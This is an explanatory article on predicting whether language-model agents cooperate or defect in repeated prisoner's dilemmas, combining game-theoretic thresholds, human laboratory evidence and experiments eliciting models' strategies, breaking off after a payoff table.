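# Predicting cooperation and defection between AI agents in repeated games

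## Repeated games, language-model agents and what it means to predict play

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same kind of choice many times, and each can react to what the other did before. Two firms that trade every month play a repeated game. So do AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or a firm and are built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) lists negotiating contracts, procuring supplies and resolving disputes among the jobs that people now give these agents. In each round, an agent can cooperate with its partner or defect, which means taking a gain that leaves its partner worse off. Whoever deploys the agent would like to know in advance which it will do.

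### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, and the points each one earns depend on both choices. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980, one player's points look like this:

| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
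|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, and any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection earns more either way, so game theorists say that it dominates. But both players can work this out, and if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

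Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a partner can punish defection. If a partner cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects in every later round, steady cooperation earns 30 points over ten rounds. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The loss of future cooperation outweighs the immediate gain if the game is likely to continue for enough rounds, and how many are enough depends on the payoffs.

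This reason to cooperate fails when the players know which round is last. The best plan against that same partner is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 32 points, because there is no eleventh round in which the partner can retaliate. If both players see this, they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. It can't start if each round is followed by another only with some probability δ, the continuation probability, because no round is certain to be the last.

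### Five rules of play

A player in a repeated game needs a rule for responding to earlier rounds. The simplest useful rules are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five numbers define such a strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, C is cooperation and D is defection. The player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected. The last column shows how each strategy plays against a partner whose moves are fixed in advance as C, D, C, D, C.

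| Rule | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Resulting moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C C C C C |
| ALLD (always defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D D D D D |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C C D C D |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C C D D D |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C C D D C |

In the first two rounds, only ALLD defects. The partner defects in round 2, so the cooperators score nothing, and in round 3 TFT, GRIM and WSLS all defect while ALLC keeps cooperating. In round 4 TFT copies the partner's cooperation from round 3, while GRIM keeps defecting for the rest of the game. WSLS also defects in round 4, because defecting on a cooperator earned it 5 points in round 3, which counts as a win. This time it earns only 1 point, which counts as a loss, so it switches back to cooperation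 in round 5 and can then be told apart from GRIM.

It took two defections by the partner to tell all five rules apart. If the partner never defects, ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS all cooperate in every round, so observers cannot tell which of the four an agent is using.

The probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1. A generous version of TFT, for instance, sometimes cooperates after its partner defects, and real agents also often have intermediate probabilities.

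### How a language-model agent makes a move

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts and processes the answers. In a repeated game the harness runs a short loop, which Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, set out early on. It writes the rules and payoffs as text, appends the moves and scores so far, and closes with a question about which option to choose. It puts the same game to the partner's model. Once both have answered, it scores the round, lengthens the history and asks again. Experimenters usually replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters such as J and F, because the words themselves might sway the answer.

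A language model produces text by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), software draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different moves on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and in the experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), choices became less deterministic as temperature rose.

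A program then has to extract the move from the model's text. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, let the models reply freely and used a program to match each reply to an option. If the program could not match a reply, it queried the model again, up to twice, and recorded a defection after the third failure. They kept such cases to at most 2 percent, but some defections in such data may not reflect a decision by the model.

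The harness also determines how many past rounds the model sees, which can greatly affect how often it cooperates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of one model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1 percent of its moves with two rounds visible and in 20.6 percent with eighty. Five of the other six models cooperated in 100 percent of their moves under both conditions. A forecast therefore has to specify both the model and the harness.

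Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of the two moves then depend on that text as well as on the original prompt. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of this reasoning on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a one-round game. Four players each keep their money or put it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once and in 33 percent when it first took fifteen reasoning steps. The size of the effect varies a great deal by model. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 of 100 trials without extended reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it.

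Reasoning seems to make models respond more to the actual payoffs in some experiments and less in others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a control game in which cooperating yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while three newer reasoning models always cooperated. The newer models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite effect for GPT-4o. When the experimenters flipped the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model's defection rate rose from 0 to 0.70 if it answered directly, but only to 0.35 if it reasoned first. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o had identified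 the game from its description and chosen tit-for-tat, a strategy suited to the usual payoffs.

A model's stated reasoning is also not a reliable guide to why it made a move. De Melo and colleagues warn that such explanations may be rationalisation after the fact. Different models draw opposite conclusions from the same history. In a sample prompt from Affonso, both players cooperated for four rounds, then only the partner defected for two. GPT-5 Nano points to the partner's repeated defections and defects. Claude Opus 4.6 also mentions the latest defection but cooperates, saying that mutual cooperation benefits both players in the long run.

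### Three different forecasts

"Predicting play" can mean forecasting how often an agent will cooperate on average, which rule it follows, or what it will do in the next round. People conflate these tasks, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

Average cooperation rates are the easiest thing to predict, but they hide how much play varies between models and partners. De Melo and colleagues had their three reasoning models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 percent and Gemini 3 52.3 percent, so a forecast of "a little over half" would have been accurate for each. In the last round against a generous partner, however, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini's move depended on the partner's reputation and displayed emotions. Together, the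 models cooperated in 91.2 percent of moves with generous partners and 17.7 percent with exploitative ones, so hardly any single game was close to the average.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can also play very differently within a single game. In the games of Han and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37 and 45 percent of the time and Qwen3 between 40 and 49 percent, depending on the size of the payoffs. Claude mostly mixed cooperation and defection within a ten-round game, whereas Qwen tended to cooperate throughout some games and defect throughout others.

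An agent's rule for responding to its partner's moves predicts its play with new partners better than its average cooperation rate does. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after the other player had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after the other player had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. If those rates hold with other partners, the model should nearly always cooperate with a steady cooperator and, after the opening move, almost never with a steady defector, so no single average would describe its play with both.

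Even an observer who knows an agent's rule may be unable to predict its next move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured memory-one strategies. They described a previous round to the model, asked for its next move, and repeated each question 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer all 50 times in every situation. GPT-5 was just as consistent after mutual cooperation, but after defecting against a partner who cooperated, it cooperated 27 times out of 50. An observer who knows this rate, which is part of GPT-5's rule, can still do no better than guess "cooperate" and be right 54 percent of the time. GPT-5's answers varied this much even though Pal and colleagues had chosen settings meant to make the models fairly deterministic.

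A forecaster can also predict play correctly without knowing the models' rules. In ten-round games between these models, where the prompt said that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. Predicting "cooperate" each time would have been right every time, because play never reached the situations in which the rules differ. When the prompt instead specified exactly 10 rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, although it had cooperated all 50 times after mutual cooperation in the earlier test. The rule inferred from an open-ended game gave the wrong move when the game had a known end.

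### Stakes and incentive structure

All of these forecasts start from some payoffs, and a forecaster will want to know what happens when the payoffs change. They can change in two ways that are easy to confuse. Here is the original game with every payoff multiplied by ten:

| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect | 50 | 10 |

And here is the original game with only the temptation raised, from 5 to 9:

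| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 9 | 1 |

In the original game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, then loses 2 for each later round of mutual defection in place of mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment cancels the gain. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten turns both numbers into 20, and one round of punishment still cancels the gain. The stakes are higher, but the incentive structure, meaning the order and ratios of the payoffs together with the chance of further rounds, stays the same. Han and colleagues write the multiplier as λ and point out that, for a player who cares only about the stated payoffs, theory predicts the same behaviour for any positive λ.

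When the temptation payoff is 9, a defector gains 6 points and still loses only 2 in each punished round, so it takes three rounds of punishment to cancel the gain. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would now average 4.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, whereas in the original game turn-taking averages 2.5. This is a different strategic problem, and a sensible player might well act differently. The same is true when the continuation probability is cut, which changes the incentives but leaves the payoff table as it was.

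A language model, however, reads the payoffs as text, and 0.03 and 3,000 are different text even when the game is the same. Only experiments can show whether an agent ignores the stakes, as theory says it should, and whether it responds to the incentives, as theory says it might. If both responses turn out to be regular, a forecaster could use the payoffs of a new deal to predict something useful about how its agents will behave before they have played a round. This leaves two questions. Can we predict what agents will do from the payoffs? And how much does chance limit those predictions when an agent cooperates 27 times out of 50 in the same situation?

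## Working out what the payoffs predict

The payoffs and the chance of another round determine what each rule would earn against each partner, and so which rule suits a player who only wants points. The examples below use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first table and, unless stated otherwise, a continuation probability of δ = 0.75, which gives an average game length of 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds.

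### When cooperation can last

Suppose the partner plays GRIM, so that a single defection ends its cooperation. A player who always cooperates earns R in the first round, R again if there is a second round (which has probability δ), and so on. The expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) = 3/0.25 = 12.

A player who always defects earns T once and then P for as long as the game lasts:

T + δP/(1 − δ) = 5 + 0.75/0.25 = 8.

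As long as both players have cooperated so far, the expected future is the same from every round. If defecting in round one doesn't leave a player better off overall, waiting to defect in round three or round seven won't either, so those cases don't need separate checks.

Cooperation earns at least as much as defection when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

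δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. When δ is at least 0.5, two GRIM players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can earn more by changing strategy alone. When δ is lower, no other rule can keep two point-maximising players cooperating in every round, because GRIM already punishes defection as harshly as possible (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments). If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8 = 0.75, so the game must last twice as long on average for GRIM to sustain cooperation.

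### When cooperation is the safer bet

The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in that formula. The calculation assumes that the player is sure of facing GRIM, and against GRIM a cooperator never gets S. A real player may instead be facing ALLD, in which case the first act of cooperation costs something. At δ = 0.75 the expected totals are:

| Player's rule | Partner plays GRIM | Partner plays ALLD |
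|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 12 | 3 |
| ALLD | 8 | 4 |

Choosing GRIM over ALLD gains 4 points if the partner plays GRIM and loses 1 if the partner plays ALLD. If the partner plays GRIM with probability p and ALLD otherwise, GRIM is the better choice when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2. The totals would be the same with TFT in place of GRIM, because the two rules make identical moves against ALLD and against each other, so a forecaster doesn't have to know which of them a cooperative partner is using.

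Now suppose the player has no idea what the partner will do and treats GRIM and ALLD as equally likely. GRIM is then better whenever its possible gain exceeds its possible loss, and the algebra reduces to

δ > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S),

which is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 here. Economists say that cooperation is risk-dominant above this value. The table shows how quickly the required confidence falls as games get longer.

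| δ | Average rounds | Gain from GRIM if partner plays GRIM | Loss from GRIM if partner plays ALLD | Chance of a GRIM partner at which GRIM and ALLD earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the risk-dominance threshold differently, from axioms that a rule for choosing among equilibria should satisfy. They showed that only one rule satisfies these axioms. Its threshold is always stricter than the equilibrium threshold.

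### Why there is often no single forecast

Theoretical predictions require such a rule because a repeated game usually has many equilibria. At δ = 0.75, two GRIM players are in equilibrium and expect 12 points each. Two ALLD players are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by cooperating alone, and they expect 4 each. Two players who take turns exploiting each other, and who both defect forever if either misses a turn, are in equilibrium too. The player who exploits first expects about 11.4 points, and the other expects about 8.6.

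These are only three examples. By the folk theorem in game theory, if δ is high enough, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can arise in some equilibrium. Predicting that the players will be in equilibrium therefore rules out very little, since both cooperation and permanent defection are possible when δ is above the equilibrium threshold.

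The prediction is much more specific if everyone knows which round is last. Backward induction, which starts from that round and works back to the first, then leads to defection in every round. In a ten-round game, each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 they would get from mutual cooperation.

This chain of reasoning depends on each player's confidence about what the other will do. A player needs no belief about the partner to justify defecting in the last round, but defecting in the first round requires believing that the partner will defect in all later rounds whatever happens. A player who doubts this may do better by cooperating for a while.

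People rarely follow backward induction all the way back to the first move. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or to pass it on. Backward induction predicts that the first player will take at once, but fewer than 10 percent did. A known end still affects how people play. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with games of a fixed length and the same expected number of rounds, and found more cooperation when the end was random. In fixed-length games, cooperation tends to collapse near the end.

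Language models have departed from the prediction even in the last round, where it is strongest. In the games of exactly ten rounds that Pal and colleagues ran, the four models other than GPT-5 cooperated to the end, passing up the extra points they could have gained by defecting in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying every payoff by λ doesn't change the equilibrium threshold, because the λ cancels from (λT − λR)/(λT − λP). It cancels from the risk-dominance threshold in the same way. At λ = 10, GRIM gains 40 points against a GRIM partner and loses 10 against ALLD, so GRIM is still the better choice when the partner plays GRIM with probability above 0.2. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change either threshold, since both formulas contain only differences between payoffs.

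The backward-induction argument doesn't depend on the payoff scale λ, because defection is the better move in the last round whenever λ is positive. Han and colleagues announced in advance that each game would last ten rounds, so the standard prediction was constant defection at all ten payoff scales. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 cooperated far more than predicted at every scale, so their play departed from the theory regardless of whether it varied with λ.

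Scale invariance is a mathematical property of the game, so predicting an agent's behavior from it requires further assumptions. Han and colleagues name two: the stated payoffs must be everything the agent cares about, and its choices must not depend on how the numbers are written. Their prompts make the first assumption doubtful. They told the models a story about a criminal interrogation and gave each one a persona, and neither grows when the penalties are multiplied by a thousand. An agent that dislikes betraying a partner might reasonably stop caring about that when enough points are at stake.

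### When choices are noisy

So far a player has always picked the option with the higher expected payoff, however small the difference. Actual choices are noisier, and the most common way to model this is the logit formula. If one option has a payoff advantage of d points over the other at λ = 1, the player chooses it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βλd)).

The number β is the player's precision. When β = 0, the player chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero. When neither action has an advantage (d = 0), the probability of choosing each is one half. Players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff.

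Stakes now matter, because λ multiplies the advantage while β stays fixed. With β = 0.5 and an advantage of 1 point before scaling, the player chooses the better option 62 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 99 percent of the time at λ = 10. Raising the stakes makes the player's choice much easier to predict, but it doesn't change the thresholds.

Higher stakes make this player more regular, which can mean either more cooperation or less. Suppose a player with β = 0.5 chooses between GRIM and ALLD at the start of a game with δ = 0.75. The advantage of GRIM depends on how likely the partner is to play GRIM:

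| Chance that the partner plays GRIM | Advantage of GRIM at λ = 1 | GRIM chosen at λ = 0.1 | GRIM chosen at λ = 1 | GRIM chosen at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 52% | 68% | over 99% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | −0.5 | 49% | 44% | 8% |

An agent that cooperates less as the stakes rise may be suspicious of its partner and making fewer mistakes, so a forecaster can't conclude from the drop in cooperation that the agent is irrational or that high stakes make it selfish.

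The partner may be noisy too, and a sensible player should allow for that. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined an equilibrium in which everyone chooses noisily and has correct beliefs about how the others choose. In a single round with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and β = 0.5, each player cooperates 34 percent of the time in this equilibrium. At β = 10, which means much less noise, the figure drops below 1 percent. As the noise disappears, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

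Whether noise breaks scale invariance depends on the formula. Goeree and colleagues also describe an older rule, from the psychologist Luce, in which the probability of choosing an option is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs. If GRIM is worth 7.5 points and ALLD 6, a player using Luce's rule picks GRIM 56 percent of the time, and still does so when the options are worth 75 and 60, so this player is noisy but ignores the stakes. Adding 100 points to both original payoffs, which has no effect under the logit formula, would lower the rate to about 50 percent. Whether a noisy agent becomes more regular at higher stakes therefore has to be tested. For people, the logit prediction has a mixed record at best. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) reports little support for it in a different set of two-player games.

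Language models call for extra caution. They sample their words with a formula of the same form, but its inputs are scores for possible next tokens, which don't necessarily move further apart when the payoffs in the prompt get bigger.

It is also easy to fit the logit formula without learning much. Goeree and colleagues point out that in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, some value of β fits any cooperation rate below 50 percent. A β of 0.4 comes close to the 20 to 25 percent cooperation seen in one such experiment, but they warn that there is no reason to expect the same value to work for other subjects. A better test is to estimate β under one set of payoffs and use it to predict play under another.

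### How well the thresholds forecast human play

Most of the evidence on the δ thresholds comes from people playing for money in games that a computer ends at random. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports one of the clearest tests, with 266 undergraduates. The experimenters fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the continuation probability. Subjects played between 23 and 77 repeated games each and were randomly rematched after each one. The last column gives cooperation in the first round, averaged over all games.

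| R | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Chance of a GRIM partner needed for GRIM to pay | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | never pays | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

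People hardly cooperated where δ was below the equilibrium threshold. They cooperated only a little more (19 and 26 percent) where it lay between the two thresholds, even though an equilibrium could sustain cooperation there. Cooperation was common only where it was also risk-dominant, and even there it ranged from 39 to 85 percent, so it did not go from rare to near-universal at either threshold. The required confidence in the partner predicts cooperation better. It ranks the three most cooperative treatments correctly and reverses only one neighbouring pair among the others.

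The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette includes a comparison that isolates the effect of the sucker's payoff, S. Kagel and Schley had 114 people play a game equivalent, after rescaling, to 5, 3, 1, 0 with δ = 0.75. By their seventh game, a little over half cooperated in the opening round. Blonski and colleagues ran a session with 20 people in which T, R, P and δ were equivalent but S was −15 instead of 0, and almost nobody cooperated. The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in both cases because it doesn't depend on S, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The second result comes from a single small session, but it is hard to explain if people consider only whether cooperation can be an equilibrium.

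People also needed practice before they responded strongly to δ. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts opening cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a person's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. Some of the best evidence for the thresholds therefore comes from people who have played the same game many times with different partners. If a language-model agent's harness keeps no record of earlier games, its prompt contains none of that experience. Its training data may have included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, but these would not necessarily have the same effect as playing fifteen games.

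*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) examines how accurately one can predict cooperation in a session without seeing anyone play. Its data cover 161 sessions with 2,612 participants, and many of the sessions come from the same experiments as the survey. People cooperated in 10.5 percent of moves where δ was below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6 percent where it was between the thresholds, and 53.6 percent where it was above both.

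They then predicted each session's average cooperation rate with models fitted to other sessions. Forecasting the same rate for every session gave a root mean squared error of about 23 percentage points. A straight line using only the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold reduced this to about 14, and a model in which people also learn from earlier games reduced it to about 12. When the models were tested on a range of distances excluded from the fitting, the errors rose to about 30, 16 and 13 points. The payoffs and δ therefore help considerably in predicting average cooperation, even under incentives unlike those used to fit the models.

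The payoffs mainly affected people's first moves. After that, people responded to the previous round in much the same way in every game. They cooperated 97 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and 5 percent after mutual defection. When only one player had cooperated, both the exploited player and the exploiter cooperated about a third of the time in the next round. If language-model agents behaved this way, a forecaster could measure the response rule once and use the payoffs only to predict the first move. But they may well behave differently. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual defection, which people rarely do.

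Economists disagree about why a threshold built from two strategies works so well. According to the survey, ALLD, GRIM and TFT account for most of what people do, which would make the simplification fairly harmless. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, argues that people instead play a rule he calls Semi-Grim, which cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomises otherwise. He shows that a robust equilibrium of this kind exists whenever δ is above the risk-dominance threshold, so the threshold could be right even if hardly anyone plays GRIM. The threshold may be wrong for agents that can communicate before choosing. Andres derived a different one for that case, and his subjects' behaviour followed it where the two thresholds' predictions differed.

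Even for people, the forecasts are weakest when δ is only slightly above the risk-dominance threshold. When δ exceeded the threshold by less than 0.15, opening cooperation in the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder studied stayed around 50 percent on average, neither rising nor falling with experience. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and δ = 0.75 is right at the edge of this range. They also simulated very long sessions with their learning model. Cooperation was reliably low when δ was below the threshold and reliably high when it was far above. In between, cooperation after 10,000 repeated games ranged from 0 to 79 percent across the middle 90 percent of simulated sessions. All the simulated players followed the same learning rule, so the sessions differed because of chance in who met whom early on and whether those first partners cooperated.

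## Testing whether agents respond to changed incentives

The thresholds predict human cooperation fairly well, but a language model that cooperates above a threshold might also cooperate below it. To find out, an experimenter has to change only the incentives in the prompt. Cooperation rates aren't enough to judge the result, because the new incentives may change what the model would do after a defection.

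In early experiments, the models played whole games. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played much like GRIM, opening with cooperation and never cooperating again after a single defection. Reviewing that work, Pal and colleagues note that GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of the game ending after each round. A very small stopping probability means a δ close to 1, where cooperation is easiest to sustain, so mentioning it should have had little effect.

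### Eliciting a strategy

Pal and colleagues ask about each situation separately instead of waiting for it to come up in a game. Their prompt describes an interaction with "another agent" over "several rounds", labels the options L and R, and gives the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in plain sentences. It explains that the final reward is the total points from all rounds, and it avoids the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then tell the agent either that this is the first round or which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the previous round, and ask it to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

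Each model answered each of these five prompts 50 times, in independent queries. The share of cooperative answers to a prompt estimates the model's probability of cooperating in that situation, so 250 answers give one memory-one strategy. The table shows the number of cooperative answers out of 50, with the model's own previous move listed first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known rule |
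|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | WSLS, with noise |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous TFT |

Forgiver defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. Fifty answers leave some uncertainty about the intermediate rates. GPT-5's 27 out of 50 is compatible with a true probability from 40 to 67 percent, and even 50 out of 50 is compatible with one as low as about 93 percent.

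These rules depend on how much history the prompt contains. When the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected 50 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. With one round of history, Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection. With two, it did so 29 times if both players had cooperated in the round before that, and never otherwise. Longer histories can matter even more. Liu and colleagues measured a collapse in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation with eighty rounds visible, and the collapse also occurred when the model answered without reasoning. The elicited strategies are therefore better for comparing two sets of incentives under the same prompt than for forecasting a long game.

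### Shortening the game

Pal and colleagues varied the horizon by adding one line to the prompt that gave the probability of the interaction ending after each round. They tested four continuation probabilities, δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, and it is risk-dominant (the safer choice) when δ is above 0.6. The first three values are well above both thresholds. At 0.5, cooperation is only just an equilibrium and is no longer the safer choice, so a player who follows the theory should be much less willing to open with it.

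These are the cases in which the answers moved, again as cooperative answers out of 50:

| δ | Average rounds | Gemini, first round | GPT-5, after DC | GPT-5, after DD | GPT-4o, after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 43 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 45 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 32 | 13 |

Gemini and GPT-5 moved in the direction theory predicts, while GPT-4o's cooperation rose and then fell. The raw counts for Gemini and GPT-4o don't match the probabilities that Pal and colleagues report elsewhere. At δ = 0.5, for example, Gemini opens with cooperation 46 percent of the time in one version and 20 percent in the other. Both versions still show a steady decline in cooperation for Gemini but not for GPT-4o.

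Claude and Llama did not respond to changes in δ. Claude played Forgiver at every value, and Llama played GRIM, apart from two stray answers. But Llama had played a generous form of tit-for-tat before the experimenters added the sentence about stopping, so adding the sentence changed its strategy even though the number in it made no difference. GPT-5 showed a similar but smaller effect. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 27 times out of 50 when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", and 43 times when the prompt gave a 1 percent chance of stopping. Researchers who compare a prompt without a stopping probability to a prompt with one can easily mistake an effect of wording for a response to incentives.

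Because Claude doesn't adjust, it would lose points against a partner that noticed. Forgiver cooperates after mutual defection, so a partner that always defects against it earns 5, then 1, then 5, and so on. At δ = 0.99 that partner expects about 301 points, against 300 from steady cooperation. At δ = 0.5 it expects 7.3 against 6, and Forgiver itself gets only 0.7. Always defecting against Forgiver earns more than steady cooperation at any δ below 1, so Forgiver isn't an equilibrium strategy at any of those values. None of the other four models' strategies did much to exploit this, though, and Claude's came first in 12 of 15 round-robin tournaments among the elicited strategies.

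Checking whether a model's strategy is an equilibrium is a poor test of whether the model responds to incentives. Llama was as unresponsive as Claude, yet its strategy, GRIM, was an equilibrium at all four values of δ because GRIM is an equilibrium for δ as low as 0.5. Gemini and GPT-5 did respond, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the four values.

Other experiments that varied the expected length of the game also found differences between models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the probability of the game ending after each round was 10, 25, or 75 percent. When it rose from 10 to 25 percent, a Gemini model's rate of cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4 to 1.7 percent. At 75 percent, the model defected unconditionally, as theory predicts for such a short game. An OpenAI model became more cooperative as the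 game got shorter, and at 75 percent it cooperated unconditionally. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that cooperation in repeated games was insensitive to δ. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could give up some of their own payoff to help others and could gossip about who had helped. Most models cooperated more when future rounds carried more weight, and the pattern was clearest for models focused on reasoning.

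### Raising the cost of cooperation

Pal and colleagues also changed the payoffs. Each player always received 10 for mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperated with a defector received 0. Defecting on a cooperator earned 10 + x and mutual defection earned each player x, so switching from cooperation to defection gained a player x in that round, whatever the partner did. They tested every whole-number value of x from 0 to 10. Changing x alters the ratios between the payoffs, unlike the payoff multiplication that Han and colleagues tested.

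The equilibrium threshold here is δ = x/10, and the risk-dominance threshold is 2x/(10 + x). At x = 5, an equilibrium can sustain cooperation if games last at least two rounds on average. At x = 9, they must last at least ten. The theory predicts that cooperation should fall as x rises, but because the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", it can't predict the value of x at which cooperation should stop. At x = 10, mutual cooperation yields no higher payoff than mutual defection.

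| x | Gemini, first round | GPT-4o, after DD | GPT-5, after DC | Llama, after CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 46 | 47 | 32 | 43 |
| 2 | 47 | 5 | 30 | 13 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| 7 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 47 |

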